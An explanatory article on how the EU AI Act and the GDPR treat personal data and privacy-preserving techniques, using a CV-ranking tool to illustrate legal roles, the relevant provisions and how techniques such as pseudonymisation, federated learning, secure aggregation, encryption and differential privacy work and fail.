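# Privacy-preserving techniques and personal data under the EU AI Act

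## What do the AI Act and the GDPR regulate, and whom do they bind?

Most AI systems learn from examples, many of which concern people, such as CVs, medical scans, photographs and posts on public websites. Two general EU laws govern what a company may do with such material. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI as something that companies sell and use. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects people whenever an organisation processes data about them, with or without AI. Privacy-preserving techniques limit what others can learn about individuals from data, a computation or a model. How much such a technique helps a company legally depends on which of the two laws applies, to whom, and from what date.

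The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Parliament and Council have amended it once, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 (the "2026 amending regulation"). Commentary from before summer 2026 may therefore cite articles that no longer exist and deadlines that have moved.

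### The AI Act: rules for a product

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, like the EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Such laws require a manufacturer to show that its product meets set requirements before it goes on sale, and inspectors can later order it off the market. The Act takes much of its vocabulary from these laws, including "conformity assessment" and "CE marking". Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The requirements for a system depend mostly on its purpose.

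The AI Act prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face-recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied only since 2 December 2026.

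After the banned practices, the AI Act regulates high-risk systems most strictly, with requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an outside conformity check. It is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as education, employment, credit or policing.

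A third tier consists of transparency duties under Article 50. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content as such. Most AI systems fall outside these tiers and carry almost no specific duties beyond a mild obligation to support the AI literacy of staff.

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, fall outside these risk tiers. They can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many systems. Because they have no single use to classify them by, the Act regulates them by capability and puts separate duties on their providers.

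The AI Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Because training happens before a system reaches the market, the GDPR is usually the law that governs a company's use of personal data to train a model. The AI Act becomes relevant to training only later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to show that its training data met the Act's quality criteria.

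### The GDPR: rules for data about people

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, and both terms are very broad. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A CV without a name can still qualify if the employment history points to one individual. Processing covers nearly anything done with data, including collecting, storing, sorting and deleting it. The GDPR therefore covers a recruiter's spreadsheet of candidates, even though it involves no AI. A system that manages load on a power grid may be high-risk under the AI Act without containing any personal data.

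Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless one of its exceptions applies, the best known being explicit consent. The categories cover a person's health, sex life and sexual orientation, race and ethnic origin, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, and membership of a trade union, as well as genetic data and any biometric data that serve to identify someone. Job applications contain a lot of such data, often by accident, as when a candidate mentions volunteering at a mosque or explains a gap year by an illness.

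The AI Act adopts these definitions by reference, so "personal data" means the same thing in both laws. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as product-safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that enshrines those rights directly. As a result, the AI Act gives individuals hardly any rights, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024) points out. A rejected applicant who wants to see the data behind the rejection, or have it erased, will mostly rely on the GDPR.

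### One tool, two companies, four roles

Both laws assign duties by role, but their roles do not correspond one to one. Article 3 of the AI Act defines its roles, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes marked. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers.

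Suppose a software company, the developer, builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It obtains old applications from several client firms, and records of which candidates those firms hired, and trains a model on this data to score new CVs. It sells the tool under its own brand and runs it on its own servers. An employer uploads the CVs it receives for a vacancy and gets back a ranked list, which a recruiter uses to decide whom to interview.

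Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. Ranking applicants clearly fits that definition, so the exemption does not apply.

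The GDPR roles are harder to assign because they depend on the activity, not the company. When the developer trains the model, it is a controller because it chooses the data and the purpose. The client firms that gave it the old applications are also controllers for that disclosure. When the employer ranks its candidates, the employer is the controller, and the developer is its processor because it scores CVs on the employer's instructions. If the developer then keeps the uploaded CVs to improve the next version of the model, it becomes a controller for that reuse because the purpose is its own, though its role under the AI Act is still that of provider, as it was throughout.

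Building the model and using it are thus separate processing activities. They involve different people's data, different purposes and, in this case, different controllers, and each needs its own legal ground. In Freshfields' view, building the model itself involves two steps that each need a legal ground: collecting the data and training on them.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed part of the problem in July 2026 in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation. According to the draft, several organisations may help to create one training dataset, and their roles need to be analysed case by case for each processing operation. A contract that calls a party a processor does not settle its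 role if that party in fact makes the decisions.

Roles under the AI Act can also shift. An employer is both provider and deployer if it has a ranking tool built for itself and uses it in-house under its own name. Under Article 25, an employer also takes on both roles if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants. The 2026 amending regulation then requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

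The two laws also differ in geographic scope. The AI Act binds any provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based. The GDPR binds companies with an establishment in the EU, and other companies only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A developer in Texas that trains a hiring tool on Texan CVs and sells it in Germany must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data. The GDPR probably does not apply to the training, but it does apply once the tool receives German applicants' CVs.

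### The principles a controller must follow

Whoever is the controller is responsible for complying with the principles in Article 5 GDPR. Most arguments about personal data in AI concern one of these principles.

- Lawfulness: the controller needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 GDPR, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and must also treat people fairly and openly.
- Purpose limitation: a controller that collects data for one stated purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one, which is an awkward rule for anyone who wants to train on old job applications.
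- Data minimisation: the data must be relevant and limited to what the purpose makes necessary.
- Accuracy: the controller must keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and must fix or erase what is wrong.
- Storage limitation: the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.
- Security, or "integrity and confidentiality" in the GDPR's wording: the controller must guard the data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
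- Accountability: the controller must comply with all of the above and be able to prove it.

These rules were not written with machine learning in mind, and data minimisation is the hardest to apply to it because developers generally expect more data to give a better model. The EDPB does not treat the principle as a ban on large datasets. Its draft asks controllers to set precise collection criteria, to consider synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) before collecting anything, and afterwards to filter, anonymise or pseudonymise the data where feasible. Privacy-preserving techniques enter data protection law mainly as ways to satisfy principles like this one.

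### Article 2(7): which law gives way?

The AI Act and the GDPR both apply to the same CV. Where they conflict, Article 2(7) of the AI Act gives precedence to the GDPR in almost all cases.

Under the provision's first sentence, EU law on personal data, privacy and the confidentiality of communications applies to personal data that anyone processes in connection with the Act's rights and obligations. Under the second, the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or three related laws, which cover the EU's own institutions, electronic communications and law enforcement. The second sentence begins "Without prejudice to Articles 4a and 59", which means that those two articles keep whatever effect they have. They are the Act's own permissions to process personal data. Article 4a allows sensitive data to be used to correct bias, and Article 59 allows data to be reused in regulatory sandboxes, which are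 test environments under official supervision. Before July 2026, the second sentence named Article 10(5) instead of 4a, because the bias rule was there.

Outside those two articles, compliance with the AI Act is no defence under the GDPR. Our developer could meet every high-risk requirement, pass its conformity assessment, and still have broken the law by training on applications it had no legal ground to use. Under recital 63 of the Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU rules. Some articles of the Act mention GDPR duties expressly, but Freshfields notes that these mentions are only clarifications and that the GDPR still applies elsewhere.

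A company can know which law prevails and still not know how to comply with both. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, said that the EDPB and the Commission were writing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, for publication that year. No first draft had appeared by June, according to *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026), but an EDPB legal officer expected it to cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. The Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, but negotiations continue and none of the proposal is law.

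### When the duties start

The AI Act's main dates, as amended, are these.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II: scope, definitions, AI literacy and the original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
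| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

The last two dates used to be 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to recital 40 of the 2026 amending regulation, Parliament and Council changed them because technical standards and official guidance were late, many national authorities were not in place, and keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs.

The standards were the biggest gap. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate data quality means. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, records the delays. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October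 2026, fourteen months before the Annex III date, one standard had appeared, on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the delay poorly used, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for the EU to buy time. This description seems mostly right for the high-risk duties, and Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, also finds the Act's structure and risk-based approach intact. It is less accurate for the rule on sensitive data, which now covers many more companies.

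The postponement could affect the ranking tool for much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. If the developer sells its first copy in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements for that version. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The GDPR has no comparable exemption for old systems, and it applied to the developer from the first application it collected.

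## Where does the AI Act mention privacy-preserving techniques?

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act had 180 recitals and 113 articles, and only a handful of them mention privacy-preserving techniques. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for them. The fullest passage on the techniques is in recital 69.

### Recital 69

Under Recital 69, the right to privacy and data protection must hold throughout an AI system's life. Two principles of EU data protection law apply whenever anyone processes personal data: data minimisation, and data protection by design and by default, which means building the protection in from the start. In the recital's third sentence, as worded on the European Commission's *Recital 69* page, the measures that providers take to comply with those principles "may include" anonymisation and encryption, as well as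 "technology that permits algorithms to be brought to the data", which lets developers train a system without copying the raw data or sending them to one another.

That last phrase describes federated learning, although neither that term nor "differential privacy" occurs in the Act. The sentence ends with the condition that the Act's data governance requirements still apply. If the developer of the ranking tool trained its model on its client firms' servers and never saw the old job applications, from December 2027 it would still have to show that those applications were relevant and representative, which is hard to do with data it cannot inspect.

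The recital uses the word "may", so it does not require anyone to use these techniques. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, explains that recitals are not binding on their own, although authorities and courts read the articles in light of them. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles.

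Recital 69 can hardly change what the GDPR requires, because its principles come from data protection law and, under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The recital is probably useful as supporting evidence. A developer that trained on its clients' servers could cite it to show that EU legislators regard this as a proper way to minimise data, but an authority could not fine a developer for choosing another way.

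### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such recital. Parliament wrote the first version, numbered 45a, and the Commission's column beside it is blank in the EU's official comparison of the two texts. In June 2023, Parliament adopted its amendments as its position for the negotiations that led to the final law. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

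Parliament used firmer language in its recital, calling on both providers and users (now called deployers) to protect people's rights with state-of-the-art measures that "should include" anonymisation, encryption and the technology that brings algorithms to the data. The final version changed "should" to "may" and dropped the references to users and the state of the art.

Recital 69 of the final text is better than Parliament's version in one respect, because it reflects that data minimisation and data protection by design apply to all personal data under the GDPR. Parliament had called them "essential" where processing involves significant risks to people's rights, which could suggest that they matter less elsewhere.

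The softening also mattered less than the change of verb suggests, because "should" in a recital would not have bound anyone either. Parliament's other, more ambitious proposal was a new article on general principles for all AI, under which every operator "shall make their best efforts" to follow six principles, including "privacy and data governance". (Parliament numbered it Article 4a, but it is unrelated to today's Article 4a on sensitive data.) The article would have had legal force, but its privacy principle amounted to complying with existing privacy law and using good-quality data. It also provided that applying the principles to AI systems in general would create no new obligations.

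The principles remain in recital 27 of the final law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Recital 27*. There are now seven, with accountability added, and the recital calls them "non-binding". It attributes them to the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group that the Commission had appointed. The main loss was probably in technical standards. Parliament's article would have required the Commission to include the principles in its requests to the European standards bodies, and those bodies to treat them as objectives when writing standards for high-risk systems. Recital 27 only encourages standards bodies to take them into account, as appropriate, for voluntary best practices and standards.

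The rule on using sensitive data to correct bias became stricter during drafting. Article 10(5) of the 2021 proposal let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose, with pseudonymisation and encryption as examples of suitable safeguards. Parliament made pseudonymisation a condition, and the adopted law requires privacy-preserving measures "including pseudonymisation". The 2026 amending regulation moved the rule to Article 4a and opened it to more companies but kept the same limitations, according to recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

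The text on attacks against trained models also became more specific. The 2021 recital on cybersecurity gave only one example, "adversarial attacks", which trick a model into making mistakes. Parliament added "confidentiality attacks", which extract information from the model. The final version, recital 76, replaces that phrase with "membership inference", an attack that tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. "Confidentiality attacks" now appears in a binding provision, Article 15(5).

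### The provisions, one by one

The table lists the recitals and articles that relate to privacy techniques or data governance. The December 2027 dates apply to Annex III uses. For AI in Annex I products, Articles 10, 15 and 26 apply from August 2028.

| Provision | Subject | Addressee | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | Privacy and data governance as an ethical principle | Everyone involved in AI | No |
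| Recital 67 | Why high-risk systems need good data and data governance | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| Recital 68 | Access to good datasets, including "privacy-preserving" access to health data | Providers, assessment bodies, researchers | No |
| Recital 69 | Anonymisation, encryption, bringing algorithms to the data | Providers | No |
| Article 4a | Safeguards for sensitive data used to correct bias | Providers and deployers that use such data | Yes, as a condition |
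| Article 5(1)(e) | Ban on building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Providers and deployers | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Article 10 | Quality and governance of training, validation and testing data | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Article 15(5) | Resilience against attacks, including confidentiality attacks | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 |
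| Article 26(9) | Using the provider's information in a data protection impact assessment | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Public summary of the content used for training | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes, since August 2025 |
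| Article 59 | Reuse of personal data in a regulatory sandbox | Sandbox participants | Yes, as a condition |
| Article 60 | Testing in real-world conditions, with deletion of participants' data on request | Providers that run such tests | Yes, as a condition |
| Article 78 | Confidentiality, and limits on the data that authorities may request | Authorities and others applying the Act | Yes, since August 2025 |

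"As a condition" means that the rule applies only to those who choose to do the activity it covers. A company that doesn't use sensitive data to correct bias doesn't have to comply with Article 4a.

Article 78(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must also secure the data and delete them when they no longer need them. This is data minimisation in nearly the same terms as the GDPR, but it applies to the authorities, while companies' minimisation duty comes from the GDPR.

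### Does anyone have to use a technique?

The table suggests that the AI Act contains no general duty to use privacy-preserving techniques. Its most direct binding reference to them is in Article 4a(1)(b), which requires "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation". Three other articles could contradict this reading.

Article 59 comes closest to Article 4a in wording. A company may reuse personal data in a sandbox only if anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not be enough, and it must keep the data in an isolated, protected environment. This technical requirement is arguably more concrete than Article 4a's, but it applies only to sandbox participants working on a short list of public-interest projects.

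Article 15(5) requires every high-risk system to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to confidentiality attacks. If someone could query the ranking tool and work out from its scores that a particular person had applied to one of the client firms, the developer might well be in breach. The developer could respond with differential privacy, limits on how many queries a user can make, or coarser scores, but the article does not prescribe any of these. Under the new Article 42(3), in the EU's text of the amendments, a high-risk system that also falls under the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in that law.

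The best argument for a wider duty rests on Article 9, which is not in the table because it concerns risk management in general. Providers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right under the EU Charter, so a model that leaks its training data poses such a risk. If a well-known technique would stop the leak with an acceptable loss of accuracy, it's hard to see how a provider could justify leaving it out. Article 9 can therefore make a technique necessary in a particular case, but only for high-risk systems and only where the provider has no other adequate way to reduce the risk.

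So the reading holds, except that a provider of a high-risk system can't treat the techniques as purely optional. For all other AI systems, Article 4a is the only generally applicable provision that requires one, and it covers only a narrow part of a company's data. If the developer of the ranking tool collects data on applicants' ethnic origin to check its scores for bias, it must pseudonymise those data, but Article 4a does not require it to pseudonymise the ordinary CVs it trained on.

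It is also unclear how much "state-of-the-art" adds. The word "including" makes pseudonymisation the minimum, and the plural "measures" implies something more, but the article doesn't list them. A cautious company would probably at least add encryption and record why it rejected stronger options.

### Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR

The GDPR contains the general duty that the AI Act lacks, in two articles that apply to all personal data, whether or not AI is used.

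Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must put in place appropriate technical and organisational measures, "such as pseudonymisation", that give effect to principles like data minimisation. It must do so both when it decides how to process the data and while it processes them, so a developer has to consider the options before training starts. By default, the controller may process only the data that each purpose requires. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them.

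Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk. It lists measures to use "as appropriate": pseudonymising and encrypting data, keeping systems confidential and resilient, being able to restore data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the measures work.

Neither article makes any one technique compulsory. Both require the company to weigh the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people. A small firm with a harmless mailing list and a developer with a million CVs therefore have the same duty but will have to do very different things to meet it. The GDPR and Article 4a differ most on this point. The GDPR treats the state of the art and cost as factors to weigh, whereas Article 4a requires state-of-the-art measures and does not mention cost.

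Supervisors also link these techniques to data protection principles. The EDPS (2025) guidance on managing the risks of AI systems breaks down fairness, accuracy, data minimisation and security into specific risks and lists technical measures that controllers can take against each one. The EDPS is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions under the AI Act, but it issued this guidance expressly as a data protection supervisor.

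Both articles therefore bind the developer when it trains the ranking tool as controller. When the developer scores CVs as the employer's processor, only Article 32 binds it directly. Article 25 then binds the employer, which may only use processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

If the developer instead sold the tool as software that the employer installs on its own machines, the developer would not handle the applicants' CVs, and neither article would bind it for that use. Recital 78 of the GDPR only encourages the makers of such products to design them with data protection in mind. The employer would still be responsible for the tool under Article 25, even though it had no part in the design. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the employer's main way to put pressure on the developer is to buy from someone else.

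## How do the main techniques work, and what does each leave unprotected?

Articles 25 and 32 GDPR let a company choose its own measures, so it needs to know what each one protects. Personal data in an AI project can leak at three points. Someone may steal or misuse the stored records, read them while a computer is processing them, or work out facts about a person from the result, which can be a statistic, a synthetic dataset or a trained model. Most privacy-preserving techniques help at only one of these points.

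For the tool that ranks job applicants, the stored records are the client firms' old applications. The computation is training the model and later scoring new CVs. The result is the model the developer sells and the scores it gives applicants.

### Stored data: pseudonymisation

Pseudonymisation replaces the identifiers in a record with a code. The developer would first list the fields that identify an applicant directly, such as name, email address, phone number and photograph, and delete those it doesn't need. It would then replace the field that links an applicant's records, such as the email address, with a code. It would store anything that can turn the codes back into email addresses separately, where the engineers who train the model can't access it.

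The two common ways to make the code are a lookup table and a keyed hash. With a lookup table, the developer gives each email address a random code and keeps the list of pairs. With a keyed hash, the developer feeds each address and a secret key into a function that is impractical to reverse and always gives the same code for the same input. If the function used no key, anyone with a list of email addresses could run them through it and see which codes match.

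Because the codes are consistent, the developer can tell that two applications came from the same person, and can find and erase a person's record on request. But *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy techniques in AI, notes that the lookup table must itself be protected, and that some risk of re-identification remains even if nobody obtains it.

That risk comes from the rest of the record. Suppose a CV describes twelve years as a ward nurse at a hospital in Graz, then a forestry degree, then a job at a sawmill. A former colleague would recognise the person at once, and a stranger could match the CV to a public career profile. Oualha calls this a linkage attack. CVs are close to the worst case for pseudonymisation, because the career history the model needs also identifies the person.

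Encrypting the database is a sensible addition because a thief who copies the disk cannot read the records. But ordinary software has to decrypt the records before it can train on them, which exposes them to whoever controls the machine.

### Federated learning: the algorithm goes to the data

With federated learning, the approach that recital 69 has in mind, the developer never collects the applications. Training runs in rounds instead:

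1. The developer's server sends the current model to each client firm.
2. Each firm works out, on its own applications, how the model's parameters should change to predict its past hiring decisions better.
3. Each firm sends back only that change, the "update".
4. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

In the simplest version, FedSGD, the update is a gradient, a list of numbers showing, for each parameter, how much the model's error would change if that parameter moved slightly. In FedAvg, each firm takes several training steps before reporting the total change to the parameters.

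The raw records stay where they are, so someone who breaks into the developer's systems finds no CVs there. But the firms compute their updates from the CVs, and an attacker can sometimes use a technique called gradient inversion to work backwards from the updates to the CVs.

In the simplest case, the server's operator can recover a record from an update by division. A neuron in the first layer of many networks multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and passes the sum on only if it is positive. If only one record, x, activates the neuron, the gradient for its weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, where c measures how strongly the error depends on that neuron. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. For example, if an applicant is 41 and has 12 years of experience, and c is −0.2, the update contains −8.2 and −2.4 for the weights and −0.2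 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by −0.2 gives 41 and 12.

If several records activate the same neuron, the division gives a mixture of them, so large batches offered some protection. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way around this. The attack recovers the records that are alone at some neuron, computes how much they contributed to the whole update, and subtracts that contribution. Some neurons that had mixed two records now hold only one, which the attack can also recover, and the process repeats.

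The test used a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and a single FedSGD update. A server that followed the rules and only inspected what it received recovered 99.7% of the pictures in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It recovered 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. From a table of smartphone motion measurements, it recovered every record in batches of 64 and 47.5% in batches of 128. The attack also recovered each record's label, which in the ranking tool would be whether the firm hired the applicant. When the server tampered with the model before sending it out, recovery stayed above 90% for batches of several hundred on many of the datasets.

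These numbers come from conditions that favour the attacker. The network still had its random starting weights, it needed a particular kind of first layer, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet extended the attack to FedAvg. A firm that trains on large batches for several steps before reporting is probably much harder to attack passively. Unusual records are also at greater risk, because they activate neurons that other records don't. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 61 records before it stalled, and these were overwhelmingly unusual ones. In a batch of applications, the nurse turned forester's record would be among the first recovered.

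*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on rows of US census income data, which are closer to job applications. A malicious server sets the model's weights so that each neuron is active only for records on one side of a line through the data. Comparing two neighbouring lines isolates the records between them, and if a slice still holds more than one record, the server divides it again in the next round. The attack recovered all 2,048 records exactly within 11 rounds, while the best earlier method needed 20 rounds and advance knowledge of how close together the records were.

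The attacker could also check mathematically which reconstructions were genuine. This matters more for tables than for pictures, because a badly reconstructed photograph looks wrong, while a badly reconstructed row of ages and incomes looks like any other row. That difficulty had encouraged the belief that tables were safer. The attack needs a fully connected network and clients that load the parameters they receive without checking them. In the main experiment, each client also computed its update on its whole dataset at once.

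Eleven rounds would be easy to get in our example, because the client firms are a handful of organisations that take part throughout, unlike millions of phones that may each appear once. Attacks are also not limited to tables and pictures. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists some that recover text from the gradients of language models and others that accumulate leakage over several rounds. With federated learning alone, the firms therefore don't have to give the developer copies of their data, but they must still trust the developer to run the server honestly.

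### Secure aggregation: hiding each update in a sum

The usual defence is to let the server see only the sum of the updates. Suppose firms A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 30.

- Firm A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74.
- Firm B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13.
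- Firm C sends 1 − 20 − 30 = −49.

The server adds these up and gets 12, the correct total, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. It learns nothing useful from any single message. Real protocols do this for every parameter, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large number so that each masked value looks random. They also need a way to remove the leftover masks when a firm drops out halfway.

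With only three firms, the sum does little to hide each firm's update. If B and C share their own updates with the developer, it can subtract them from the sum to get A's. A malicious server can also send B and C a rigged model that always produces an update of zero, so that the sum is A's update alone. Even if no one cheats, the sum reveals something about the records behind it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference, and that developers therefore typically combine it with differential privacy.

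Secure aggregation also doesn't change the final model, because the averages are the same as they would be without the masks. If the model memorised an applicant's history, an attacker may still be able to extract it (a later section covers attacks on trained models).

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Three other techniques protect data during almost any computation, including the scoring of new CVs on the developer's servers.

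Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random pieces, called shares, and gives them to different parties, who calculate with the shares. For example, a scoring step might multiply an applicant's years of experience, 12, by the model's weight for experience, 5. The employer wants to hide the first number and the developer the second. Two parties each hold one share of each number, with 12 split into 4 + 8 and 5 split into 9 + (−4).

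Adding is easy, since each party adds its own shares. Multiplying takes some preparation. Before the scoring starts, the parties receive shares of two random numbers that neither of them knows, say 7 and 3, and of their product, 21. They hold 7 as 2 + 5, 3 as 1 + 2, and 21 as 10 + 11. They then do the following:

1. They jointly reveal 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Because the 7 and the 3 were random, these differences say nothing about the secrets.
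2. The first party computes 10 + 5·1 + 2·2 + 5·2 = 29.
3. The second party computes 11 + 5·2 + 2·5 = 31.

The sum of 29 and 31 is 60, which is 12 times 5, and neither party saw the 12 and the 5 together. Each multiplication of two secrets uses up prepared random numbers and requires the parties to exchange messages, and a model may need millions of multiplications for one CV. Comparisons, such as checking whether a sum is positive, take many more messages. The protection depends on the parties not pooling their shares, so it means little if the developer controls both computers.

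Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer to do the calculation. The employer encrypts the CV, the developer's server calculates on the encrypted version, and only the employer can decrypt the score. In a toy scheme with small numbers, the secret key is 1001. To encrypt a 1, the employer adds a small even number and 1 to any multiple of 1001. For example, 57 × 1001 + 6 + 1 = 57,064 and 23 × 1001 + 10 + 1 = 23,034 are both encrypted 1s. To decrypt, the employer divides by 1001. An odd remainder means 1 and an even remainder means 0.

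The server, which doesn't have the key, can multiply the two encrypted numbers. The product leaves a remainder of 7 × 11 = 77, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the correct answer to 1 × 1. But the remainders, or "noise", have grown from 7 and 11 to 77. If the server multiplies again by an encrypted 1 with a remainder of 15, the noise becomes 1,155. This is more than the key, 1,001, so the employer gets a remainder of 154, which is even and decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

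Real schemes use very large numbers, because a key this small would be easy to guess. They also periodically run a special step that shrinks the noise without decrypting anything, and this step accounts for a large part of the computation. *Regulating AI by Design*, a chapter of a training course published on an EU website, describes homomorphic encryption as still too complex and resource-intensive for widespread use. Homomorphic encryption also does not prove that the server ran the right calculation.

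A trusted execution environment, or enclave, relies on hardware instead. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the operating system, the cloud company and the developer's own administrators cannot read. For the ranking tool, the steps would be these:

1. The developer loads the scoring program into the enclave.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
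3. The employer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it has reviewed.
4. Only then does the employer send the encrypted CVs and the key to open them.
5. The program decrypts the CVs inside the enclave, scores them and returns encrypted results.

Inside the enclave, the program works on readable data at close to its normal speed. The overhead comes mostly from encrypting whatever goes in and out, plus the need for special hardware. This makes enclaves much easier to use with a large model than the two cryptographic methods, but the guarantee is weaker. It depends on the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by watching memory traffic, timing or power use. The employer also has to be sure that the program it approved doesn't log the CVs.

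All three techniques hide the inputs but do not protect the output. A model trained inside an enclave can memorise as much of its training data as a model trained outside one.

### Differential privacy: limiting what the result reveals

Suppose the developer reports that 130 people in its training data disclosed a disability. A client firm then adds one applicant, and the reported count changes to 131. Anyone who knows who was added can tell that this person disclosed a disability. Exact counts can reveal personal information in this way, however large they are.

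Differential privacy adds randomness so that the result would look almost the same with or without any one person. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

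Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and if ε and δ are both 0, the result cannot depend on the data at all.

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ at one in a million, it would expose one complete record on average. This is why Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

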